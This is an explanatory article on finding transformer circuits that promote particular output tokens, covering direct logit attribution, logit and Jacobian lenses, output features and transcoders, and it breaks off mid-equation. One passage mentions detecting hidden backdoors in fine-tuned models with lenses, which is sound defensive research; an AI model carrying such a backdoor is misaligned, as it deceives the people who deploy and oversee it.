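# Identifying circuits that promote particular output tokens in transformer models

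## How a transformer chooses its next token, and what a circuit is

A language model takes in text and scores every token that could come next. Tokens are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of fifty thousand entries or more. To write a sentence, the model outputs one token, adds it to the text and runs again. Most current language models are transformers, which are neural networks built from a stack of similar layers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies the computations inside such networks. Researchers in this field often try to explain a single output by finding which internal steps raised the score of the token that came out and how those steps connect. They call a connected set of such steps a circuit.

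The idea of studying circuits came from image recognition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Zoom In* after tracing how a vision network recognizes a dog's head from its eyes, fur and snout. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, but only to toy ones with at most two layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) then built tools, described in *Circuit Tracing*, that draw a circuit for one prompt at a time in an 18-layer model. A companion paper applied them to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

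### From prompt to probabilities

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG", completing the acronym. The acronym is fictional, so the model had to derive the letters from the prompt.

The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers it learned for that token in training. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. These vectors, one for each position in the text, are the starting state of the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to.

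In each layer, an attention block first moves information from earlier positions to later ones. This is how information about the word "Digital" can reach the last position, where the model predicts what comes after the "N". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer list, passes each entry through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the original length. The entries of the long list are the MLP's neurons.

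Neither block overwrites what it reads. If $r^{(i)}$ is the residual vector at some position after layer $i$, and $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$ are the outputs of that layer's attention block and MLP, then

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}.$$

So after the last layer, the vector is the original token vector plus everything the layers added at that position. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

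To turn the final vector into a prediction, the model rescales it to a standard size (normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score, or logit, per token. The softmax function converts the logits $y$ into probabilities:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{y_w}}{\sum_v e^{y_v}}.$$

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) points out that logits have no absolute scale. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. If the logit of "DAG" is 2 higher than that of a rival token, "DAG" is about 7.4 times as probable, whether the two logits are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101.

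### The two halves of attention

An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head adds its own output to the residual stream. At position $t$, one head adds

$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s,$$

where $x_s$ is the residual vector at position $s$ and $A_{t,s}$ is the share of attention that position $t$ gives to position $s$. The shares for any one $t$ add up to 1.

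The query-key part of the head sets the shares. It computes a query vector from position $t$ and a key vector from each position $s$, takes their dot products and puts these through a softmax. The output-value part, $W_O W_V$, sets what the head copies from each position that has a share. Elhage and colleagues found a consequence of this separation in one-layer models. If a single head raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". This is because the query-key part links "keep" with "in" and "at", the output-value part links "keep" with "mind" and "bay", and nothing in the head combines all three words.

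The division also makes it possible to run the model once, record all the attention shares, and then treat them as constants. In a model that has only attention layers, and with normalisation set aside, this makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens, which is far easier to analyse. Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention in the same way, so their method accounts for what attention moved but not why attention moved it. On the acronym prompt, they found that the word "National" had very little influence on the logit of "DAG". They suspect that it acts mainly by shifting attention, which their method cannot detect.

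### Splitting a logit into contributions

Since the final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is a sum as well. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use this to measure how much each layer adds to the score of the top token. In slightly simplified notation, the logit of token $w$ is

$$y_w = \frac{1}{\sigma} \sum_c c^{\top} G\, u_w,$$

where $c$ runs over everything written at the last position, $u_w$ is the unembedding vector of $w$, $G$ is a fixed learned scaling and $\sigma$ is the size of the final vector. Even the original token vector has a term in the sum. Elhage and colleagues observe that this term tends to hold plain word-pair statistics, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

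Because $\sigma$ depends on all the terms at once, the contributions add up exactly only if $\sigma$ is held at its value from the actual run. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses a rougher method, leaving out the normalisation when scoring heads in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3 models, and treats the result as an approximation that needs a separate check.

Not all transformers still use a plain running sum. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) reports that some frontier models now carry several residual streams side by side and mix them with learned weights. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) describes another variant, in which a block reads a content-dependent weighted average of earlier outputs. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not extend naturally to these designs. Freezing the mixing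 weights for one prompt would presumably restore a simple sum, as freezing attention does.

### Direct and indirect effects

On the acronym prompt, an exact split of the logit would pick out late units that write strongly towards "DAG". It would not explain how those units became active, and the interesting computation may all have happened earlier in the model.

Ameisen and colleagues traced the earlier steps in terms of features, learned units that are rarely active and often match a concept people can name. Features for the word "Digital" are active at that word's position. Attention carries their output to the last position, where it activates features that promote a D as the first letter. These features activate a "say DAG" feature, which raises the logit of "DAG". Similar chains start from "Analytics" and "Group".

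McGrath and colleagues use three terms to describe effects in such chains. The total effect of a unit is the change in the logit when someone alters the unit and lets everything after it respond. The direct effect is the change when all other units keep their original values. The indirect effect is the change that reaches the logit through later units.

Some invented numbers show how far these can diverge. Say that one unit of activity in the "Digital" feature adds 0.5 to the letter feature, that each unit of the letter feature adds 2 to "say DAG", and that each unit of "say DAG" adds 3 to the logit. Let the letter feature also add 1 to the logit by itself. Per unit of activity:

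| Feature | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Digital" | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| letter D | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| "say DAG" | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A ranking by direct effect puts "say DAG" first and drops "Digital" altogether. A ranking by total effect puts "say DAG" last. (In a real model the nonlinearities make this arithmetic hold only for small changes.)

Direct and total effects also differ in measurements on real models. McGrath and colleagues compared them in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". Removing an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, while the effect of removing a very late layer was almost entirely direct. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined the 45 components with the largest direct effects on multiple-choice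 answers and found that their direct and total effects were only loosely correlated. The top two had a much smaller total effect than their direct effect would suggest, and one component worked mostly through later heads that promote the correct letter.

A head can also have an indirect effect by changing where a later head attends. Elhage and colleagues found pairs of heads that together continue a repeated sequence. A head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before it. A second-layer head, which they call an induction head, uses these records as keys. It matches the current token against them, attends to the position just after the token's earlier occurrence, and copies the token there.

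The meaning of "direct" varies between works. In McGrath and colleagues' sense, a unit at an earlier position can never affect the output directly, because at least one attention head has to carry its information to the output position. Ameisen and colleagues treat frozen attention as part of the connection between features, so in their graphs the "Digital" features have a direct connection to the logit as well as a longer route through the letter features. The ordinary derivative of one unit with respect to another does not isolate direct effects, because it combines direct and indirect routes. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds that in a model with a residual stream, a direct effect may skip many layers.

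### What counts as a circuit

Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, consisting of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, requiring only that the parts jointly contribute to some computation or behaviour. A great many subgraphs would meet this loose standard.

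Stricter definitions also require a circuit to account for the model's behaviour. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) requires a circuit to be sufficient to produce the behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires the circuit's output to equal the model's on the whole task. A trivial graph can also meet this condition, so the definition needs a separate requirement that the circuit be small. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use two measurements. They set everything outside the circuit to its average activity and measure how much of the behaviour remains (circuit faithfulness, ideally 1). They then do the same to the circuit itself (circuit completeness, ideally 0).

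The most useful sense of "circuit" for explaining an output token lies between these. It is a small set of model components, with the connections between them, that accounts for a behaviour, and whether it does so has to be tested. Any such circuit depends on the researcher's choices. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists the main ones: how the researcher defines the graph, which variables they intervene on and how they measure faithfulness. Circuit work also varies in scope, and Barez and colleagues separate work that seeks one circuit for a whole task, such as comparing numbers, from work that traces a single prompt. The DAG chain comes from tracing a single prompt, so by itself it is evidence about one acronym.

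A circuit promotes a token when it raises that token's logit relative to the logits of other tokens, either directly or through later components. Lowering every other logit by 2 has the same effect as raising the logit for "DAG" by 2, because softmax produces the same probabilities in both cases. A circuit can promote a token that the model does not produce, if something else promotes another token more.

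Many neurons respond to unrelated things, which makes them awkward components for a circuit. Olah and colleagues describe one in a vision network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, almost at right angles to the others, so any one neuron takes part in many features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models.

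Superposition is a major reason researchers turned from neurons to learned features, including those of transcoders, which are trained substitutes for MLP layers. The case against neurons has since weakened. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found a circuit of about 200 neurons that was nearly perfectly faithful and complete on a standard test of subject–verb agreement.

### The order of work

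*MechRL* (2026) describes a general three-step routine for finding circuits: choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, define the graph of components, and prune the graph until only the part needed for the behaviour remains. Explaining a particular output token takes a few more steps.

1. Choose the target token, and a rival to compare it with.
2. Choose the units: attention heads, neurons or learned features.
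3. Compute an attribution graph, which estimates how much each unit contributes to later units and to the output, and prune it.
4. Read the graph as a chain of steps, grouping units that play the same role.
5. Test the chain by changing units inside the original model and comparing the result with what the graph predicts.
6. Check whether the same circuit is at work on other prompts and behind other answers.

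The fifth step matters most when the units are learned features, because the graph then describes a rewritten copy of the model. Ameisen and colleagues warn that such a copy can match the original's output while using different mechanisms.

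## Choosing the target token and finding what writes to it directly

To explain why a model output "basketball", a researcher first has to choose a quantity to measure. It can be the logit of "basketball", the difference between that logit and a rival token's, the probability of "basketball", or the sum of the logits of the few most likely tokens. The same components can rank quite differently under these measures, so the circuit a researcher finds depends partly on which one they choose.

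### Four ways to measure an output

In an invented model with only three tokens in its vocabulary, the logits after a prompt about an athlete are 6 for "basketball", 5 for "football" and 1 for "Paris", which gives "basketball" a probability of 0.73. The table shows the result when one more component writes to the residual stream.

| What the component does | "basketball" logit | "basketball" minus "football" | "basketball" minus "Paris" | Probability of "basketball" |
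|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.73 |
| Adds 1 to both sports | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Adds 1 to "basketball" only | 7 | 2 | 6 | 0.88 |
| Takes 1 from "football" | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0.88 |

Measuring only the "basketball" logit gives full credit to the component that raises the logits of both sports, although that component doesn't change the difference between them. It also misses the component that lowers the "football" logit, which helps "basketball" almost exactly as much as raising the "basketball" logit would.

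The difference between the two sports' logits handles both of these cases correctly. But it leaves out whatever made the model name a sport at all, without which it might have output "Paris". A researcher can compare the target with "football" to investigate why the model chose this sport, but needs a second comparison, with "Paris", to investigate why it named a sport rather than a city.

Probability takes every rival into account at once, but it is harder to divide among components. If a component adds a small amount $c_v$ to the logit of each token $v$, the log-probability of the target $w$ changes by about

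$$\Delta \log p_w \approx c_w - \sum_v p_v\, c_v.$$

This is the component's contribution to the target minus its average contribution to all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. The component that adds 1 to both sports gets a credit of only 0.005, because the sports already hold 99.5% of the probability. If "Paris" also had a logit of 6, the same component would get 0.42. Its credit therefore depends on how much probability other components have already given the two sports. Probability also saturates, so adding 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.99 raises that probability only to 0.996.

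Some studies start from several top logits at once. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced how Qwen-3 models store and retrieve facts about a user. They started from the fewest top logits that covered 80% of the probability, up to five, and measured their interventions by the change in the probability of the model's top prediction. In the invented example, the 80% rule would select both sports. If each logit is weighted by its probability, the component that raises both sports would add about 1 to the sum, and the one that raises only "basketball" would add 0.73. The component that lowers "football" would reduce the sum, even though it helps "basketball" win. A sum like this helps explain why a model gave a certain kind of answer, but it is a poor guide to why one answer beat the runner-up.

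### Rivals, matched prompts and token boundaries

A logit difference has a compact form. If $\tilde h$ is the final vector after normalisation, and $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the unembedding vectors of the two tokens, then

$$y_A - y_B = \tilde h^{\top}(u_A - u_B).$$

Anything the two unembedding vectors have in common cancels out of the logit difference. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to divide logit differences among features learned from the unembedding vectors themselves. For the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the score for "bug" in Qwen3.5-2B was 20.37 higher than the score for "insect", and the features with the largest shares of that difference concerned software defects.

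This contrast suits their purpose of separating the senses of "bug", but "insect" was never a likely continuation. "Report" or "ticket" would probably be a better comparison token for learning why the model wrote "bug" and not some other word. A good comparison token is usually one that the model nearly produced, or one that would have been correct after a small change to the prompt.

The example also shows a limit of any measure built on tokens. All senses of "bug" share a single unembedding vector, so the logit alone is not enough to tell which sense the model was using. Using eight of their features per sense, however, He et al. identified the intended meaning of 20 ambiguous words in Qwen3.5-2B with 90% balanced accuracy, compared with 41% when they shuffled the training labels.

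The formula needs a correction in some models. After the unembedding, Gemma-4 models apply a softcap, a nonlinear function that squeezes large scores towards a ceiling, which is why He and colleagues left them out of their main comparison. A researcher can use the scores from before the cap, since the cap does not change their order.

A contrast can also come from changing the prompt. For example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" can be paired with the same sentence about a football player, preferably one whose name has the same number of tokens. Components that respond only to the sentence frame contribute about equally on both prompts and cancel in the comparison, leaving the contributions that depend on the name. Ameisen and colleagues instead paired a known name with an unknown one ("Michael Batkin") and kept the features active on at least one prompt of each pair. The drawback of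 matched prompts, as with logit differences, is that they remove whatever the two sides share, even if the model needs it to answer.

Models score tokens rather than words, so a logit difference can fail to distinguish two answers that start with the same token. If "San Francisco" and "San Diego" both begin with the token "San", their logit difference at the first position is zero, regardless of what the model has already computed about the city. The researcher then has to measure one position later or compare answers with different first tokens.

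The target token in the acronym prompt from the previous section is easy to misidentify. The token that Ameisen and colleagues write as "DAG" is really "dag", because the model's tokenizer marks capitals with a separate "Caps Lock" token. Vocabularies also differ between models. All 20 ambiguous words that He and colleagues tested are single tokens in Qwen3.5, but only 13 are single tokens in a Llama-based model.

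A researcher who has chosen the right token can still look for it at the wrong position, because a model may begin its answer with "The" or a quotation mark. Mao and colleagues avoid this by ending each prompt inside a structured record, just after the quotation mark that opens a field. The next token then has to be content, such as one of the four commands ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE.

### Direct logit attribution

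With the target fixed, the researcher can look for the components that write to it directly. As the previous section showed, each of them has its own term in the logit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the common name for computing that term, direct logit attribution. For a component with output $c$, a target $A$ and a rival $B$, it is

$$\text{DLA}(c) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, c^{\top} G\,(u_A - u_B),$$

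where $G$ and $\sigma$ are again the learned scaling and the frozen size of the final vector. Dropping $u_B$ gives the contribution to a single logit. The component can be an attention head, a whole MLP layer or a learned feature, in which case $c$ is the feature's activation times the vector it writes. It can also be a neuron, and Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders.

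For example, suppose the unembedding vectors are (2, 1) for "basketball" and (2, −1) for "football", ignoring the scaling. A component that writes (1, 0) adds 2 to both logits, so their difference doesn't change. A component that writes (0, 1) adds 1 to the "basketball" logit and subtracts 1 from the "football" logit, increasing the difference by 2. Even a very long vector scores zero if it is at right angles to the difference between the two unembedding vectors.

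The method needs only one run of the model and one multiplication per component. It misses several things, the largest being the indirect effects of anything upstream, such as the "Digital" feature in the acronym example. Ameisen and colleagues tested how much this matters by ablating features and recording the change in the output. A feature's influence over all paths through the graph predicted the change significantly better than its direct connection to the output did.

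Freezing $\sigma$ also hides a component's effect on normalisation. Suppose a component writes a long vector that favours no token. Its direct attribution is zero, but it makes the final vector larger, so normalisation shrinks every logit difference. If this cuts the logit difference between "basketball" and "football" from 2 to 1, the odds of "basketball" over "football" fall from about 7.4 to 2.7.

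Cancellation can also mislead. If one layer adds 5 to a logit and a later layer removes it, direct attribution lists a strong promoter and a strong suppressor whose contributions correctly sum to zero. A researcher who reads only the top of the list will see the promoter and miss that its effect was cancelled.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

An older technique asks about the whole residual stream instead of one component. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the residual vector $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ and applies the model's final steps to it straight away:

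$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. *J-Lens*, a LessWrong post about a replication attempt, describes the result as the token the model would guess if it stopped at that layer. Apart from normalisation, the logit lens gives a running total of the direct contributions. A sudden rise in the logit for "basketball" between two layers therefore points to a layer that wrote to it.

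The reading is meaningful only if middle layers store a concept along the same direction that the output uses, which they may not. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding, since later layers can rotate and mix whatever earlier ones produce. They cite Belrose and colleagues, who found that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails completely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens, which trains a map for each layer so that its readout matches the model's final output. Because of this training target, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer, which is a drawback for anyone tracing intermediate steps.

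That criticism of the tuned lens comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each entry of one vector changes when each entry of another changes slightly. The J-lens uses the Jacobian from the residual vector $h_\ell$ at position $s$ to the final residual vector $z$ at the same or a later position $t$, and averages it:

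$$J_\ell = \underset{s \le t}{\text{mean}}\; \frac{\partial z(t)}{\partial h_\ell(s)}.$$

The average runs over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. The result is one matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers that follow:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)).$$

The J-lens with $J_\ell$ set to the identity matrix is the logit lens. $J_\ell$ corrects for the change of coordinates between a middle layer and the output. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, so the J-lens adds little when a researcher only wants to find the late components that write to a token. It helps most in the middle layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found the logit lens useful but less reliable. Fitting the J-lens takes many backward passes per prompt, but it only has to be done once per model, and Neuronpedia's *Jacobian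 Lens* page has ready-made lenses for 36 open models.

Direct attribution measures what a component added to a given logit on a given prompt, while a J-lens score estimates how much a vector would make the model more likely to output a token, on average across many contexts and at any later position. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top J-lens token was "orange" across a range of layers, and it switched to "edly", the token that came next, only in the final layers. Reading "orange" as a candidate next token would therefore have been a mistake.

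The paper also gives causal evidence that these directions affect output. When Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens just before the answer. The researchers replaced the activation's "Soccer" component with a "Rugby" component of equal size, leaving the rest unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials.

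They then split a fuller representation of each concept into a part built from a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part held only 6–7% of the variance, yet swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. A part's share of the variance is evidently a poor guide to whether it will put a word in the output.

The J-lens covers only single tokens, and its readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of a model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives the original paper's useful range as 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Part of the early noise seems to come from the method rather than the model. *R-lens*, a follow-up post, introduces a version that holds some nonlinear factors constant during the backward pass so that errors build up less. On the token "Jordan", this version showed "basketball" at layer 4, while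 the J-lens first showed it at layer 20. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested.

A J-lens's top token can also depend on the language of the text used to fit it. He and colleagues fitted one J-lens on English and another on Chinese for Ministral-3-8B. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, while lenses refitted on the same language differed on at most 10% of prompts. However, the same unembedding feature dominated both scores in up to 78% of prompts. A J-lens token is therefore better evidence about a concept than about the exact word or language that the model is preparing to output.

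When Petrowitsch and colleagues used lenses to read the weight changes in models with hidden backdoors, the J-lens raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. A refinement called the J++-lens averages over each cluster of similar activations separately and gives noisy clusters less weight. It ranked the backdoor's words higher than the logit lens did in all 12 of their settings.

Lenses of this type do not identify circuits. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* distinguishes finding a model's variables from finding its algorithm, and describes the J-lens as a tool for finding variables. The J-lens can show that "basketball" is present at layer 20, but not which components put it there.

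### Output features and how to recognise them

When the units are learned features, the direct writers often include some that appear mainly to promote one token. Ameisen and colleagues call these output features and label them "say X", as with the "say DAG" feature in the acronym circuit. Output features are common in late layers, whereas input features, which respond to particular tokens in the prompt, are common in early ones.

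The usual way to spot an output feature is to multiply the vector it writes by the unembedding matrix and look at the tokens with the highest scores. For a "say green" feature, these should be "green" and its variants. The texts that activate the feature should also show it active at positions where "green" comes next, in sentences that otherwise differ, and not just on the word "green" itself.

Both clues can mislead. Ameisen and colleagues studied a feature that detects a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9, but at first they thought it represented sums ending in 5 because of the text that followed it.

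Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a clearer failure. When a model was asked for the colour of grass in one word, two middle-layer features with almost the same profile became active. Both were active in texts about green, and the tokens they promoted most were all related to green. Inhibiting one of them changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

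The effective feature connected to later features for naming colours, including a "say green" feature. The other connected to features for writing colour codes, and inhibiting it when the researchers asked for the hex value of green changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

Anthropic then collected ten groups of three to five look-alike features. Only one feature in each group affected the answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to pick it out. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the correct feature's average rank was 0.457 when Claude was given only the texts that activated each feature. Adding the list of promoted tokens barely helped (0.446). Adding the later features that each feature feeds into instead helped more (0.381), and providing all three gave 0.355. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, and the groups were deliberately hard. Still,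 a list of promoted tokens is weak evidence about a middle-layer feature, because most of that feature's effect runs through other features. The list is stronger evidence about a feature in one of the last layers.

A late-layer feature that strongly affects the answer isn't necessarily an output feature, either. In Qwen-3 8B, which has 36 layers, Mao and colleagues found a group of features around layer 34 that took part in both storing and retrieving facts. Ablating the group lowered the probability of the answer about 47 times as much as ablating a random feature from the same layer. Copying the group's activity from one prompt to another changed 110 of 200 predictions, but never to the source prompt's answer, which "say X" features should have carried over. The group seems to carry some state that the model needs to answer from context, while other components supply the word.

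The surest way to test a "say X" label is to change the feature inside the original model and see whether X in particular becomes more or less likely.

### Why there is no single feature for "during"

The label "say X" suggests one feature per token. Ameisen and colleagues tested this with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A true "say during" feature would have been active on all twelve. They found no such feature, and each one they did find was active on only some of the prompts. The features also seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew. (Their transcoders for this model ranged from 300,000 to 30 million features.)

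This is an example of feature splitting, in which a learned feature is narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Splitting is likely because transcoders are trained to reproduce the MLP's output with as few active features as possible. To write "during" in a sentence about a war, a transcoder could use one general feature for the word and another for the context. If it has enough features, it can instead learn a single feature for "during" in the context of war, so that only one feature is active instead of two.

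A related fault, feature absorption, leaves gaps in the general feature. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own, more specific features. A general "say during" feature could similarly fail to activate on just those prompts where a narrower feature activates instead.

A token is likely to be promoted by several features rather than one. A search for features that are active on every prompt may therefore find none, as happened here. Searching on a single prompt will find some, but perhaps only the ones for that kind of sentence. If the model still outputs the token after one feature is ablated, other features may also be promoting it.

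Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by grouping features that play the same role into a supernode. They do this by hand, which is laborious and probably loses information. Grouping also makes prompts harder to compare, since different members of a group may be active on each. A smaller transcoder would give more general features but capture less of the model's computation. Other researchers have proposed dictionaries that learn both broad and narrow features.

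The test does not establish that Haiku has many separate mechanisms for "during", because the number of features depends partly on the size of the transcoder, which the researcher chooses. The model itself has one unembedding vector for each token, and every component that directly promotes "during" must write along it. A researcher can therefore compare prompts without relying on a shared feature by adding up the direct contributions of all active features to the "during" logit on each prompt, then checking whether the features that contribute most receive similar inputs. The test also covered only one word. "During" appears in almost every kind of text, and a token with a narrower use, such as a rare surname, may well split into fewer features.

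### Components that suppress tokens

Direct attributions can be positive or negative, and both deserve equal attention because some components help the target by lowering a rival token's logit. On the Michael Jordan prompt, for example, the basketball features had negative connections to "football".

Other components push down the target itself. McGrath and colleagues found late MLP layers that lower the logit of whichever token is ahead. A token can therefore win even though some of the largest contributions are against it, and adding up only its promoters will overstate its final logit. To find suppressors, the researcher has to read the bottom of the ranking as well as the top. The feature displays of Ameisen and colleagues list the tokens that each feature pushes down most, next to those it pushes up. Suppressors can also drop out later in the analysis, because one option for computing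 influence in a graph sets all negative connections to zero.

Suppression is hardest to find when it works through another feature. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names keep them inactive. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, but an attribution graph shows only active features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared prompts about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin. Batkin's name is unknown to the model, so the "can't answer" features stay active and appear in the graph for that prompt.

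Statistics gathered over many prompts do not solve the problem. Methods that find connected features by checking which are active together will miss a feature that reliably switches another off, since the two are rarely active at the same time. Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating the active features one at a time and listing the inactive ones that then switch on, which would not require a matched prompt.

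## Choosing the units: attention heads, neurons or learned features

Direct logit attribution can score anything that writes to the residual stream, so researchers still have to choose the units of a circuit. They can treat each attention head and each MLP layer as one unit, split the MLP layers into neurons, or train a second network that re-expresses the MLP layers as learned features. Heads and layers are few enough to study one by one, but each has many unrelated functions. Neurons and learned features have narrower functions, but far more of them are active on a prompt, and learned features reproduce the model imperfectly.

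### Whole heads and layers

Much early circuit work on language models used attention heads as the units. The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with 144 heads. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model outputs "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers measured the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" and traced it to 26 heads.

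Three of these heads, the name movers, attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. They could copy "John" equally well, so other heads have to direct their attention away from it. Several earlier heads detect that the second "John" repeats a name, some by matching the two occurrences directly and some through the induction mechanism described above. Four inhibition heads then carry this information to the last position, where it changes the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John".

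The circuit also includes two negative heads, which attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, and eight backup heads. The backup heads do little until someone ablates the name movers, and then they take over the copying (an example of self-repair). When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar prompts, the model kept 87% of its logit difference.

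This kind of analysis can explain why a head attended to one name and not the other, which a method that freezes attention cannot do. But it left GPT-2's MLP layers in place without explaining them. That gap matters more when the answer is not in the prompt. To name Michael Jordan's sport, a model has to recall a fact, and MLP layers do much of the recall. Learning that a certain MLP layer promoted "basketball" narrows the search very little, because one such layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons.

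Head-level circuits exist in newer models. Arora and colleagues compared circuit-finding methods on a benchmark that includes the indirect-object task, using circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers. The score is the average distance between faithfulness and its ideal value of 1 across circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. In Llama 3.1, the best methods scored 0.01 on the indirect-object task, while random selection scored 0.74. On two sets of multiple-choice science questions, the best scores were 0.11 and 0.15.

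Those methods chose individual connections between components. Methods that kept or removed whole components scored no higher than 0.19 on the indirect-object task, perhaps because some of a head's connections can serve the task while others serve something else. These scores don't show whether Llama's heads play the same roles as those in GPT-2 small.

### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

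An early demonstration of learned features, Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023), split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The tool for this is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that takes an activation vector $x$, computes a much longer list of feature activations $f$, and rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

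The function $g$ usually sets negative values to zero. Training penalises the autoencoder for reconstructing $x$ inaccurately and for using many features at once. The autoencoder therefore learns to represent each activation vector as a sum of a few feature vectors, which people can often interpret.

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model. Describing a circuit also requires the connections between points, which are awkward to compute with an SAE. If one feature comes before an MLP layer and another after it, the effect of the first on the second passes through every neuron in that layer and depends on what else is active.

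A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP layer with sparse features, which it computes from the MLP's input and uses to predict the MLP's output. If attention and normalisation are frozen, each unit of an earlier feature's activity contributes a fixed amount to a later feature's input. The only remaining nonlinear step determines whether the later feature becomes active.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads from one layer but can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual vector that layer $\ell$ reads, the activations of that layer's features are

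$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big).$$

JumpReLU gives zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is then a sum over the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

A per-layer transcoder has only the term with $\ell' = \ell$. Training a CLT minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, both summed over all layers:

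$$L = \sum_{\ell} \big\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big).$$

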